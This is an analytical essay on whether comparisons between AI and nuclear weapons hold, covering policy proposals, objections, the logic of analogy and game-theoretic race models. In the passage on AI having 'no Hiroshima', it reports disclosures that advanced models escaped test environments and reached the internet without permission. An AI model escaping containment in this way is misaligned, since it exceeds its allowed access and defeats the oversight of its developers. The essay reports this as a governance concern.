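# Arguments that the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is sounder than its critics allow

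## The comparison and the case against it

In debates about artificial intelligence, a nuclear analogy uses something people have learned about nuclear weapons or nuclear technology to infer something about AI, such as how dangerous it is, how states will compete over it, or what sort of institution could control it. Critics reply that differences between the two cases, called disanalogies, block the inference. Both sides are mostly discussing frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Some are discussing superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task.

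Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that analysts have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but she judges that the comparison to nuclear weapons has become the dominant one. Both politicians and scholars use it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 academic works that draw lessons for governing AI from the nuclear case.

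### Who makes the comparison, and what they infer

The best-known example is a one-sentence statement that hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed in May 2023. It said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as ...". *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) recounts that the statement came within months of ChatGPT's release, when policymakers were looking for an earlier technology that had combined great promise with the danger of mass destruction. The signatories compared only the scale of the dangers and asked for attention in proportion. They did not claim that AI works or spreads like a nuclear weapon, and they made the same comparison with pandemics.

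Several prominent people go further and propose an "IAEA for AI", a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material around the world. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, who led the design of the first atomic bombs and was later haunted by the result. Hassabis neither accepted nor rejected the parallel, but argued for an international institution with the IAEA as a guide, according to Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued for an agency on the IAEA's scale, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has proposed one too. The argument is that inspectors helped to contain one dangerous technology, so they might help to contain another.

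People who call for a new Manhattan Project, after the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs, draw nearly the opposite lesson. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme on that model "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the present race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons cites both as signs of a mindset she thinks mistaken. Speakers can evidently use nuclear history to argue for racing or for restraint, depending on whether they start with the Manhattan Project in 1942 or the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

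The warnings of company heads are often looser. A *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026, which the Azerbaijani site Minval republished in Russian, collects several. Elon Musk has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recommends Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his staff and has compared himself to the Manhattan Project physicist Leo Szilard. He also describes the most powerful models as nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. It is not always clear what a listener should conclude from such remarks, except that the speaker takes the matter seriously.

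### Four things "nuclear" can stand for

Defenders and critics of the comparison disagree partly because they often mean different things by "nuclear". The word can refer to at least four things: a physical process with civilian and military uses, a weapon, a rivalry between two superpowers, and a system of treaties and inspections.

The physical process is fission. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Each split releases energy and two or three neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. A reactor holds that reaction steady and uses the heat to make electricity, while a bomb lets it multiply until the material blows itself apart, within about a millionth of a second. Ordinary uranium won't work in a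 bomb. The fissile material must be either uranium enriched in its rare lighter isotope or plutonium, which reactors produce and engineers then separate from the spent fuel. Fission is therefore dual use, with both civilian and military applications. Amodei's remark about nuclear material draws on this sense of the word, and so did Bill Gates when he said in 2019 that nuclear technology and AI were both promising and dangerous.

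"Nuclear" can also mean the weapon and what it does to a city. The United States tested the first one in New Mexico in July 1945, then destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, illustrates the change of scale in a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). More than 300 American bombers were used to burn Tokyo in March 1945, killing over 100,000 people, while the attack on Hiroshima used one aircraft carrying one bomb. Musk's warning and the 2023 statement's reference to nuclear war both rest on this destructive power.

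A third group of speakers means the Cold War. The American monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Both countries went on to build arsenals so large and so well protected that neither could disarm the other with a surprise attack. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction, or MAD, because each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) dates this condition from the late 1950s. MAD is the extreme case of deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening harm that outweighs the gain. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth takes Oppenheimer's image of the Cold War rivals as two scorpions in a bottle and applies it to the United States and China, and to competing AI companies. Talk of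 a Manhattan Project mostly belongs here too, since the aim is to arrive first, although the original project began as a race against Germany.

Finally, the system for controlling nuclear weapons centres on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and has been in force since 1970. Panda describes it as a bargain in three parts. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, subject to checks that their programmes stay peaceful. The states that had set off a nuclear explosion before 1967 promise to work towards disarmament. IAEA inspectors carry out the checks by accounting for the nuclear material inside a non-nuclear state and verifying that none has been diverted to a secret weapons programme. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and no state has used one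 in war since 1945, though the *Foreign Affairs* essay disputes how much credit the treaties deserve for either fact.

Someone can accept the comparison in one of these senses and reject it in the others. Showing that no inspectorate could police AI doesn't show that AI is less dangerous than a bomb, nor does the danger give any reason to think that an NPT for AI would work. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials discussing superintelligence draw on the Manhattan Project, the American nuclear monopoly and deterrence theory, which provide evidence for different claims.

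### The objections

Few critics reject the comparison entirely. On 10 February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, held a roundtable in Washington with more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. The first finding in its summary is that the analogy is "informative and incomplete". Participants saw real parallels in that both technologies have civilian and military uses, drew enormous investment (under $50 billion for the Manhattan Project, over $400 billion for current AI data centres), and quickly became a subject of diplomacy. They also thought the differences called for new policies, and doubted that anyone could build a full counterpart to the non-proliferation system. Because the summary reports a discussion, it is better evidence of what informed people thought than of who was right. Five differences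 recur there and elsewhere.

One objection is that AI has a much broader range of uses than nuclear fission. Horowitz and Kahn hold that AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that people use across most of the economy, like electricity, and that fission is not. They write that fission's most important application in world politics is the bomb, and that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI is not itself a weapon, and its most common uses will probably be commercial, or military ones such as decision support that involve no weapon. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, which cites Horowitz, likewise finds AI less like nuclear weapons than like electricity. Klyman and Piliero add that they find no boundary within AI like the one regulators can draw within nuclear technology. A country can run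 reactors for power without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, so inspectors know which activities to watch for. But the AI system that helps a chemist find a new drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and the one that writes a firm's mass emails could as easily write disinformation.

The most damaging objection to plans for an AI inspectorate is that AI is intangible and easy to copy. Horowitz and Kahn frame it in terms of excludability, the extent to which someone can keep others away from a resource. Nobody can make a bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are scarce, so a cartel of suppliers can decide who gets them. They see no equivalent in AI. The nearest candidate is compute, meaning the processing power that developers use to train and run models, and the chips that supply it. The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow, since one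 Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production and depends on machines from a single Dutch manufacturer, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly moved advanced chips into China on a large scale, Chinese firms have a strong incentive to catch up, and developers can use better algorithms to get more out of the same hardware. A finished model is software, and anyone with access to its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can copy them like any other file. Klyman and Piliero accept that chips offer some control over who can build the most advanced models, and count this as the one fortunate similarity with the nuclear case. But they think very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer releases it openly, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data. Panda also raises a problem of measurement. The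 IAEA can use physics to estimate roughly how much plutonium or enriched uranium is enough to matter for a weapon. No one can state the dangerous quantity of compute with similar confidence, because data, training methods and system design also matter so much.

Private firms build AI, whereas governments built the bomb and kept control of it. This difference particularly worried participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable. Several said that talk of a Manhattan Project hides the most important fact about the present, which is that the US government is not the main builder of these systems and cannot manage them through secrecy or direct control. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two. Gibbons points out that armies guard their warheads, while an AI company makes money by getting its product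 to as many users as it can. She adds that the executives who decide when to release a model answer to investors. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, but voters chose that president, Congress can impeach, and officers may refuse an unlawful order.

Horowitz and Kahn also distinguish technologies that a state either has or lacks from those it can have more or less of. Even a crude, old nuclear weapon changes how every other state must treat its owner. They cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites at Natanz and Fordow in June 2025, which followed from long-standing fear that Iran would acquire one. Owning the oldest model of aircraft carrier or machine gun gives a state no comparable standing. They argue that AI is like carriers and machine guns in this respect. Its value rises with its performance, so there is no single moment of acquisition for other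 states to prevent. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception, because it could give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. But they regard that idea as ambiguous and unproven, and they add that AI short of superintelligence already has strategic value, unlike a partly built bomb.

The last common objection is about evidence. Everyone knows what a nuclear weapon does, but the risks from AI, according to the roundtable summary, are uncertain, changeable and spread across civilian and military life, and specialists disagree about the worst of them. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, reports that some experts see little hard scientific evidence that AI threatens human existence. These experts say the nuclear parallel draws attention away from likelier troubles, such as a failure of AI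 that runs national infrastructure. *Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, objects that equating AI with the sudden, extreme effects of a nuclear attack invites the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race.

AI has also had no Hiroshima, and this part of the objection is as much about politics as about proof. The *Foreign Affairs* essay acknowledges recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that their advanced models had escaped test environments and reached the internet without permission. The disclosures alarmed Washington, but the incidents are remote from most people's lives and have not yet done large-scale harm, so the essay doubts that they can produce the sustained pressure that lasting oversight would need. Panda considers the possibility that no such moment will ever come. AI might instead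 improve step by step while companies and armies absorb it, with effects that build up over decades, as those of electricity and aviation did. In that case, he suggests, the first years of the nuclear age would be the easiest part of nuclear history to read too much into.

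## When a difference defeats an analogy and when it does not

Critics and defenders of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons can always find another difference or similarity, so it helps to write the argument out and see which of them matter. In the usual form, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, a familiar case (the source) and a less familiar one (the target) share some feature P. The source also has a feature Q, so the target probably has Q too, or something close to it. The case for an AI inspectorate fits this form. Nuclear technology and AI are both dangerous and dual use (P). Inspectors manage to keep track of nuclear technology (Q), so they could probably keep track of AI too.

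Calling the conclusion of an analogy "probable" often overstates what the analogy supports. In 1769 the chemist Joseph Priestley noted that there is no electrical influence inside a hollow charged shell, just as there is no gravitational pull inside a hollow shell of uniform density. He suggested that electrical force might therefore weaken with the square of the distance, as gravity does. The encyclopedia entry treats this as an argument that the idea was worth taking seriously, not that it was likely. Similarly, a comparison may justify studying an AI inspectorate and still be much too weak to justify building one.

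### Which differences count

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments by analogy in a table, with one column for the source and one for the target, using terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is everything the two cases are known to share, and the negative analogy is every known difference. The neutral analogy is whatever is true of the source but still unsettled for the target, and an argument by analogy tries to settle something in this group. AI and nuclear technology both have civilian and military uses, which is part of the positive analogy. The ease of copying software is part of the negative analogy. The neutral analogy includes the lasting balance that the Cold War powers reached, since it is not known whether rivals in AI could reach one.

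Counting each similarity for the analogy and each difference against it is a bad way to use the table. The encyclopedia entry borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who observed that "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody should expect congruent lines to do so. Klyman and Piliero's own table lists ten things that nuclear weapons and AI have in common and ten that are true only of AI, so counting would produce a tie.

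Hesse also considered how P and Q are connected within the source. Discussing one of her examples, she called an argument strong if the shared features help to cause Q, and weak or invalid if the differences "tend causally to prevent" Q in the target. *The Material Theory of Induction*, by Norton, turns this passage into a general guideline. Hesse also held that an analogy fails when the target turns out to lack an essential property of the source. For example, physicists had modelled the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid, which keeps its quantity as it moves. Hesse thought this analogy became unacceptable when they found that heat can turn into work, so that its quantity changes.

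That verdict seems too sweeping. An engineer calculating how fast heat leaks through a wall can still treat heat as a flow, because no heat is turning into work there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects more generally that what counts as essential depends on what someone is trying to infer. It prefers an account by the philosopher Paul Bartha, who requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and Q, and no critical disanalogy, meaning no known difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the target. In his geometric example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so one might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. A difference between boxes and rectangles weakens this guess only if the proof about rectangles relied on something that has no counterpart in three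 dimensions.

Suppose that P brought about Q in the nuclear case, given certain background conditions. Anyone who infers Q for AI as well assumes that P and those conditions are present there too, and that nothing new prevents Q. A difference between the two cases counts against the inference only if it removes P, removes one of the conditions or adds an obstacle. No difference defeats "the nuclear analogy" in general, because people draw many inferences from nuclear history, each with its own Q.

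Some differences even strengthen an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, and some scientists infer that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica, but the argument is stronger for ancient Mars than for the planet today because cold hinders life. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out a difference between nuclear weapons and AI that can have a similar effect. The strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state has a force that could survive an attack and strike back, while AI has no obvious plateau. This difference strengthens the argument that AI rivals will keep racing, though it weakens the hope that they will settle into a Cold War balance.

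People who follow the rule know what to look for, but they still have to find it. Norton thinks that no formal scheme will ever separate good analogies from bad ones, and that only facts about the particular case can do it. One of his examples is the ether. Sound and water waves both travel through a medium, which is plainly part of what makes them waves, so nineteenth-century physicists inferred that light needed one too. They had a causal connection in the source and knew of no difference that would break it, but their inference was wrong.

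### One difference and two conclusions

Critics often mention that people can copy model weights, and this difference defeats the claim that inspectors could account for AI as they account for uranium. Accounting works for uranium because it is a physical stock. If someone diverts a kilogram, a kilogram is missing from the store, and an inspector who checks the stock against the records has a chance of noticing. Someone who copies a file of weights leaves the original where it was, so an inspector would find nothing missing, and no ledger would show how many copies existed elsewhere. Accounting depends on diversion leaving a shortage, and copying leaves none, so the argument would fail even if AI resembled uranium in every other way.

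A defender can reply that inspectors should count chips, which are physical. That is a new argument about a different target, so it needs its own test. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling compute, concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

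Nuclear history can be used to argue that rivals who fear losing will cut safety. That argument rests on three assumed causes: coming first brings a large advantage, precautions take time, and neither side can count on the other to slow down. None of these depends on whether the product is a physical object or a computer file, so a developer who skips a week of testing to stay ahead gains a week in either case.

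Copying could still make the pressure stronger or weaker. If a rival can steal the finished AI model, coming first is worth less, which might make the race less intense. But theft would also keep competitors close together, and a model of technology races by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, which Hatz summarises, suggests that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. Neither effect removes the causes of the pressure, so this objection does not defeat the argument, though the argument could still be false. Someone still has to show that the fear of losing led nuclear programmes to take risks, and that AI developers are in a similar position.

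Klyman and Piliero don't say which conclusions the entries in their table affect, and some affect far fewer than they seem to. The entry that AI "has not yet caused mass deaths" may affect how soon governments act, but it hardly affects how much harm AI could do. They are right, though, that open release counts against any plan to contain AI the way nuclear weapons have been contained. But they draw on nuclear history themselves when they call for a safety technology for AI that a country would be glad for its rivals to have. Their model is permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead, which by their account the United States shared with the Soviet Union. The reason for sharing such locks was that each side is safer if the other keeps control of its weapons, and the ease of copying model weights doesn't change that. A lack of trust may be a bigger obstacle. According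 to Hatz, a study by Ding of past nuclear cooperation found that sharing the more complex safety technologies takes close technical work and a high degree of trust, since each side risks exposing sensitive information.

### Hatz's defence of the comparison

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, defends the comparison more broadly. She thinks it often doesn't depend on similarity, though critics assume it does. Her evidence is the review of 43 works. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for writing in English that paired "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "atoms for peace". She scanned titles, abstracts and introductions, and found further works through reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain, which she defined broadly enough to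 include the dynamics of the Cold War. She left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed that existing treaties or law cover particular applications such as AI-enabled weapons.

She sorts the 43 works by the problem they address. Some concern the early years of a powerful technology and cover the period between the discovery of fission and the first attempts at international control. Scholars in this group disagree about secrecy, for instance. Grace found that Leo Szilard's efforts to keep fission research quiet had limited or ambiguous success but probably contributed to later censorship, while Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can damage both deliberation and trust. Others deal with security and strategy between states. Most of these scholars avoid calling AI development as a whole an arms race,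 because AI isn't a particular weapon. Their proposals include MAIM, in which states would deter a bid for dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it, and O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", in which participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and restrict the supply of essential inputs to everyone else.

A third area is international institutions and agreements. The IAEA is a favourite model, but most analyses stress its limits, citing its trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software and the speed of AI development. Baker is more hopeful, and argues that verification might become manageable if governments concentrated on chips and developed the methods early. The remaining works are about safety regulation within a country, and they borrow more from reactors than from bombs. Wasil and colleagues want AI developers to demonstrate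 that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance, as nuclear operators must. Others look to the laws that make nuclear operators liable for accidents, or to the industry's systems for reporting incidents. Hatz describes this group as quite optimistic. The relevance rule partly supports this optimism, since a regulator can demand proof of safety from a known company before it releases a model, whether or not someone could copy the model afterwards.

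Hatz finds that these authors use nuclear history for three purposes that don't require AI and nuclear weapons to be closely similar. It provides concepts, such as deterrence and stability, for describing strategic competition and for saying precisely how AI differs. It provides warnings, both from policies that failed and from successful ones that wouldn't suit AI. It also widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss. After 1945 governments considered giving an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities, so a similar idea for compute no longer seems absurd.

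This is weaker evidence than it may seem. The works entered the review because they already drew lessons from nuclear history, and the rule against works that don't engage with a nuclear case probably also removed many short, sceptical articles. The review can show that researchers find the comparison useful, but not that their conclusions are true. MAIM, Hatz's own example of a nuclear concept reworked for AI, proves only that the concept could be reworked. Whether such threats would deter anyone depends on how similar AI is to the Cold War in the conditions that made deterrence work. Concepts can also mislead the people who use them. In the nineteenth century some physicists compared atoms to tuning forks and searched the light atoms emit for musical patterns, until quantum mechanics gave a different explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that an unproductive analogy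 can become entrenched as researchers build data to fit it.

Warnings drawn from nuclear history also depend on AI being similar to nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They infer that rivals won't accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. The warning is persuasive because a state shut out of AI would have the same reason to refuse. But Hatz also credits the analogy with the lesson that the IAEA model won't suit AI, which is the conclusion of the analogy's critics. If we credit the analogy whether or not a nuclear policy transfers to AI, nothing could count against it.

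Her point about imagination is the strongest, because a single example is enough to show that something is possible. Zaidi and Dafoe found that influential people in the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving up the monopoly. That is a fair answer to anyone who says states would never discuss doing so. But the example gives no reason to expect such schemes to succeed, and Zaidi and Dafoe describe the support for them as sometimes "tenuous and cynical".

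Hatz largely concedes the critics' case on institutions, accepting that directly replicating the IAEA would be inappropriate. Her defence therefore supports studying nuclear history but offers little support for copying the agency. She is right that the two technologies needn't be much alike overall. The psychologist Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements themselves are similar. But the relations that produce Q must still hold in both cases.

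### The trouble with a single case

It is hard to find out what produced Q because there has been only one nuclear age, with no others to compare it with. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) lists major differences from AI, including that the world is not now on the brink of total war and that companies may take the place of national programmes. Even without these differences, Ord writes, the development of such a technology is complex and partly a matter of chance, so it might not turn out the same way twice. He advises readers to treat the story as another traveller's account of a journey "in a nearby land", and not as a map.

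Ord also has a partial answer. Five powers tried to build the bomb during the Second World War (the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union), and comparing their efforts provides something of a natural experiment that shows which steps were hard. A uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, because with slow ones the heat drives the uranium apart before the reaction has gone far enough. The American programme missed this for two years, until the British explained it, and the evidence suggests that the Germans never considered a fast-neutron bomb. Political commitment mattered as well. After committing fully, the United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of its programme as in the three years before.

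These comparisons are good evidence about what it takes to build a bomb, though the five programmes were not independent. The British gave their results to the Americans, Soviet spies took information from both, and everyone was working under the pressure of the same war. We can't make similar comparisons for the period that followed, because the world has had only one Cold War between nuclear superpowers and one NPT. Most proposals for governing AI draw on that later period.

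Zaidi and Dafoe call this the "n=1" problem, where n is the number of observations. They point out that a single large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend giving less weight to how the episode ended and more to the steps along the way, such as how leaders reacted to new information, formed beliefs and chose strategies. This is sensible because one episode contains many decisions, but it can't make up for gaps in the record. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that there is much less historical work on the Soviet side, so they rely mainly on American history and on what its historians chose to investigate.

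Zaidi and Dafoe also judge that the failure of international control in 1946 was overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than it needed. Mistrust was growing, the United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world, and their expectations were far apart. This makes the relevance rule difficult to apply. If several causes were each sufficient, we can't tell from the outcome which of them mattered most, or say with much confidence which differences between 1946 and today would change it. For example, Zaidi and Dafoe think that today's great powers know more about one another and are less ideologically opposed than the two powers were then. That difference is encouraging if the plan failed because of ideology, but it may not matter if the plan failed because neither side would trust the other with a decisive weapon.

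### Nuclear winter instead of nuclear war

Some critics reject one nuclear comparison and propose another. In their CISAC essay against all-or-nothing thinking (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, February 2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that the comparison with a nuclear attack relies on an early Cold War picture of the danger and ignores what people learned later. They suggest nuclear winter as a better comparison because they see AI as a disruption of global systems whose effects spread in complex and uncertain ways. Their examples of disruption already under way are AI-powered disinformation, social media algorithms that increase polarisation, and synthetic media that weaken the public's shared sense of reality.

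A nuclear war might cause a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would disrupt the climate and harvests would fail. A 2022 estimate for a war between the United States and Russia, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why a nuclear weapons ban would threaten, not save, humanity* (2024), puts the possible deaths from food shortages at more than five billion. Comparing AI to nuclear winter, as Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack propose, therefore suggests a different way for the harm to arrive, but not a lesser harm. The 2023 statement on extinction risk, which they criticise, could mention nuclear winter without calling for any less attention.

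Their comparison has to pass the same test as the others. An analogy is weaker the less anyone knows about its source, and nuclear winter is itself uncertain. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter* (2026) raises the question of whether any limited nuclear war would stay safely below the threshold for it, given the risk of escalation. Nuclear winter would also begin with one event, the burning of cities, while the AI harms in the essay build up from many separate uses. This difference does little harm to the argument if the conclusion is that indirect damage can be large and hard to predict, since the damage spreads because some systems depend on others, however it begins. The difference matters much more if the conclusion is about prevention, because governments can avoid a nuclear winter by avoiding a nuclear war, but avoiding any single act would not stop disinformation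 and polarisation from building up.

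## Races between states and the fear of a rival's lead

Some defenders of the comparison concede nearly every technical difference between AI and the bomb, but base the comparison on how governments see the two technologies. They argue that governments treated the bomb as something a rival must not get first, and now treat AI the same way. If that attitude drove the nuclear arms race, it could also drive an AI race in which governments give up safety for speed.

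American officials have described AI as a contest the United States must win. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, quotes a March 2026 White House document that refers to a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said that if the United States doesn't win in AI, "then it's game over". In May, President Trump postponed an order to set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models before their release. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. He signed a weaker version on 2 June.

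The postponement looks like a government loosening a precaution to protect a lead, but it isn't a clear example. Politico, which Ferguson cites, attributed it to opposition from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI "czar". Investors also have commercial reasons to mention China. A political action committee backed by an OpenAI co-founder and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has raised more than $125 million and argues that AI rules would help China gain superiority.

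### The security dilemma

The theory behind this defence is the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950. Suppose one state builds missiles only because it fears an attack. Its rival can't tell why the missiles were built and may not survive if it trusts the wrong neighbour, so it builds missiles too. The first state knows it never meant to attack, so it sees no innocent reason for the rival's missiles, takes them as a sign of hostility and builds more. Both states wanted only protection, but they have spent a great deal of money and are less safe than before.

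In 1978 Robert Jervis added that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when weapons for the two purposes look alike. AI for computer security currently seems to meet both conditions. By Ferguson's account, Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. Anthropic gave more than 50 large organisations access to the model as a precaution. But such a model can be used to find flaws either to repair or to exploit, and an official in Beijing can't tell which use Washington has in mind. Ferguson also cites Naveen Krishnan's point that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to find and patch them all, though Ferguson allows that defence may regain the advantage over time.

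Some strategists think that superiority makes a country safer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which questions that view, traces it to A.F.K. Organski's theory that a clear preponderance of power prevents war, because the stronger side doesn't need to fight for what it wants and the weaker side would be foolish to try. On this theory, a large American lead in AI would make war less likely once it existed. The risk would be higher while the lead was still growing, because a rival that expected to fall permanently behind would have a reason to act before that happened.

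### A race between two teams

The security dilemma explains why rivals try to keep up with each other, but not how much safety they will give up to do it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this tradeoff, in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c − s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

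A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If the maximum capability, *μ*, is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skipping precautions.

Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and there is never a disaster, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and its AI works in nine-tenths of those cases, so its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. Both teams therefore have a reason to lower their safety, and complete safety won't last.

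The teams stop cutting safety when a further small cut would lose a team as much as it gains. If both teams are at *s*, a small cut of size *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*. Each extra win is worth *s*, because with *e* = 1 the team gets nothing from losing, so the gain is *εs*. The cut also adds a disaster risk of *ε* in the half of races the team would have won anyway, for a loss of *ε*/2. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = 1/2, which is the Nash equilibrium, the point at which neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. Each team still wins half the time, but half of all races now end in disaster and each team's payoff has dropped to 0.25.

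For any number of teams without information, the equilibrium is *s = μ/(en)*, or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. The paper also solves the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Its formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
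| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

As one might expect, less enmity and a greater role for skill reduce the risk. More surprisingly, knowledge increases it. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the more capable team always wins, and it chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by *e*. With *e* = 1, a team that is 0.8 ahead chooses safety of 0.8, while a team that is 0.1 ahead chooses only 0.1. With two teams, the average lead is a third, so the average risk is two-thirds.

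These percentages rest on untested assumptions, such as a single prize, teams that understand the odds, and no chance to negotiate, so they are not forecasts. But the model shows that rivals who dread a disaster can still make one likely. Armstrong and colleagues designed it for AI and say that it also applies to other races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

The last column also bears on a common argument for racing, that a country with a big lead could slow down to make its AI safe without being overtaken. The arithmetic supports this if the lead is real and everyone knows about it. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that in a race to superintelligence this buffer would be "completely absent". Spying is one reason to think they may be right. Hatz reports Ord's conclusion that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the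 first bombs, key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

### When the rival is behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn as they race. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and moves up by chance. In every period it can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, a weaker version that it understands better, or nothing. The most powerful version is the most likely to win and also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state at the top level has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk, so a state benefits from waiting unless its rival reaches that level first.

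One result is that safety research can increase the total risk. In an example with fairly low enmity, the state that is behind deploys its riskiest version only if the chance of disaster is below about 17%. If engineers bring the chance down from 18% to 16%, each deployment is a little safer, but the state that would have waited goes ahead, and a disaster becomes more likely overall. These percentages depend on illustrative numbers. Two further results are that improvements always help once the technology is safe enough, and that they are more likely to help between bitter enemies, who were going to deploy anyway. The paper's example of where safety research might increase the risk is autonomous weapons. Major powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous ones for fear of horrific mistakes, and a partial improvement could persuade them to stop waiting.

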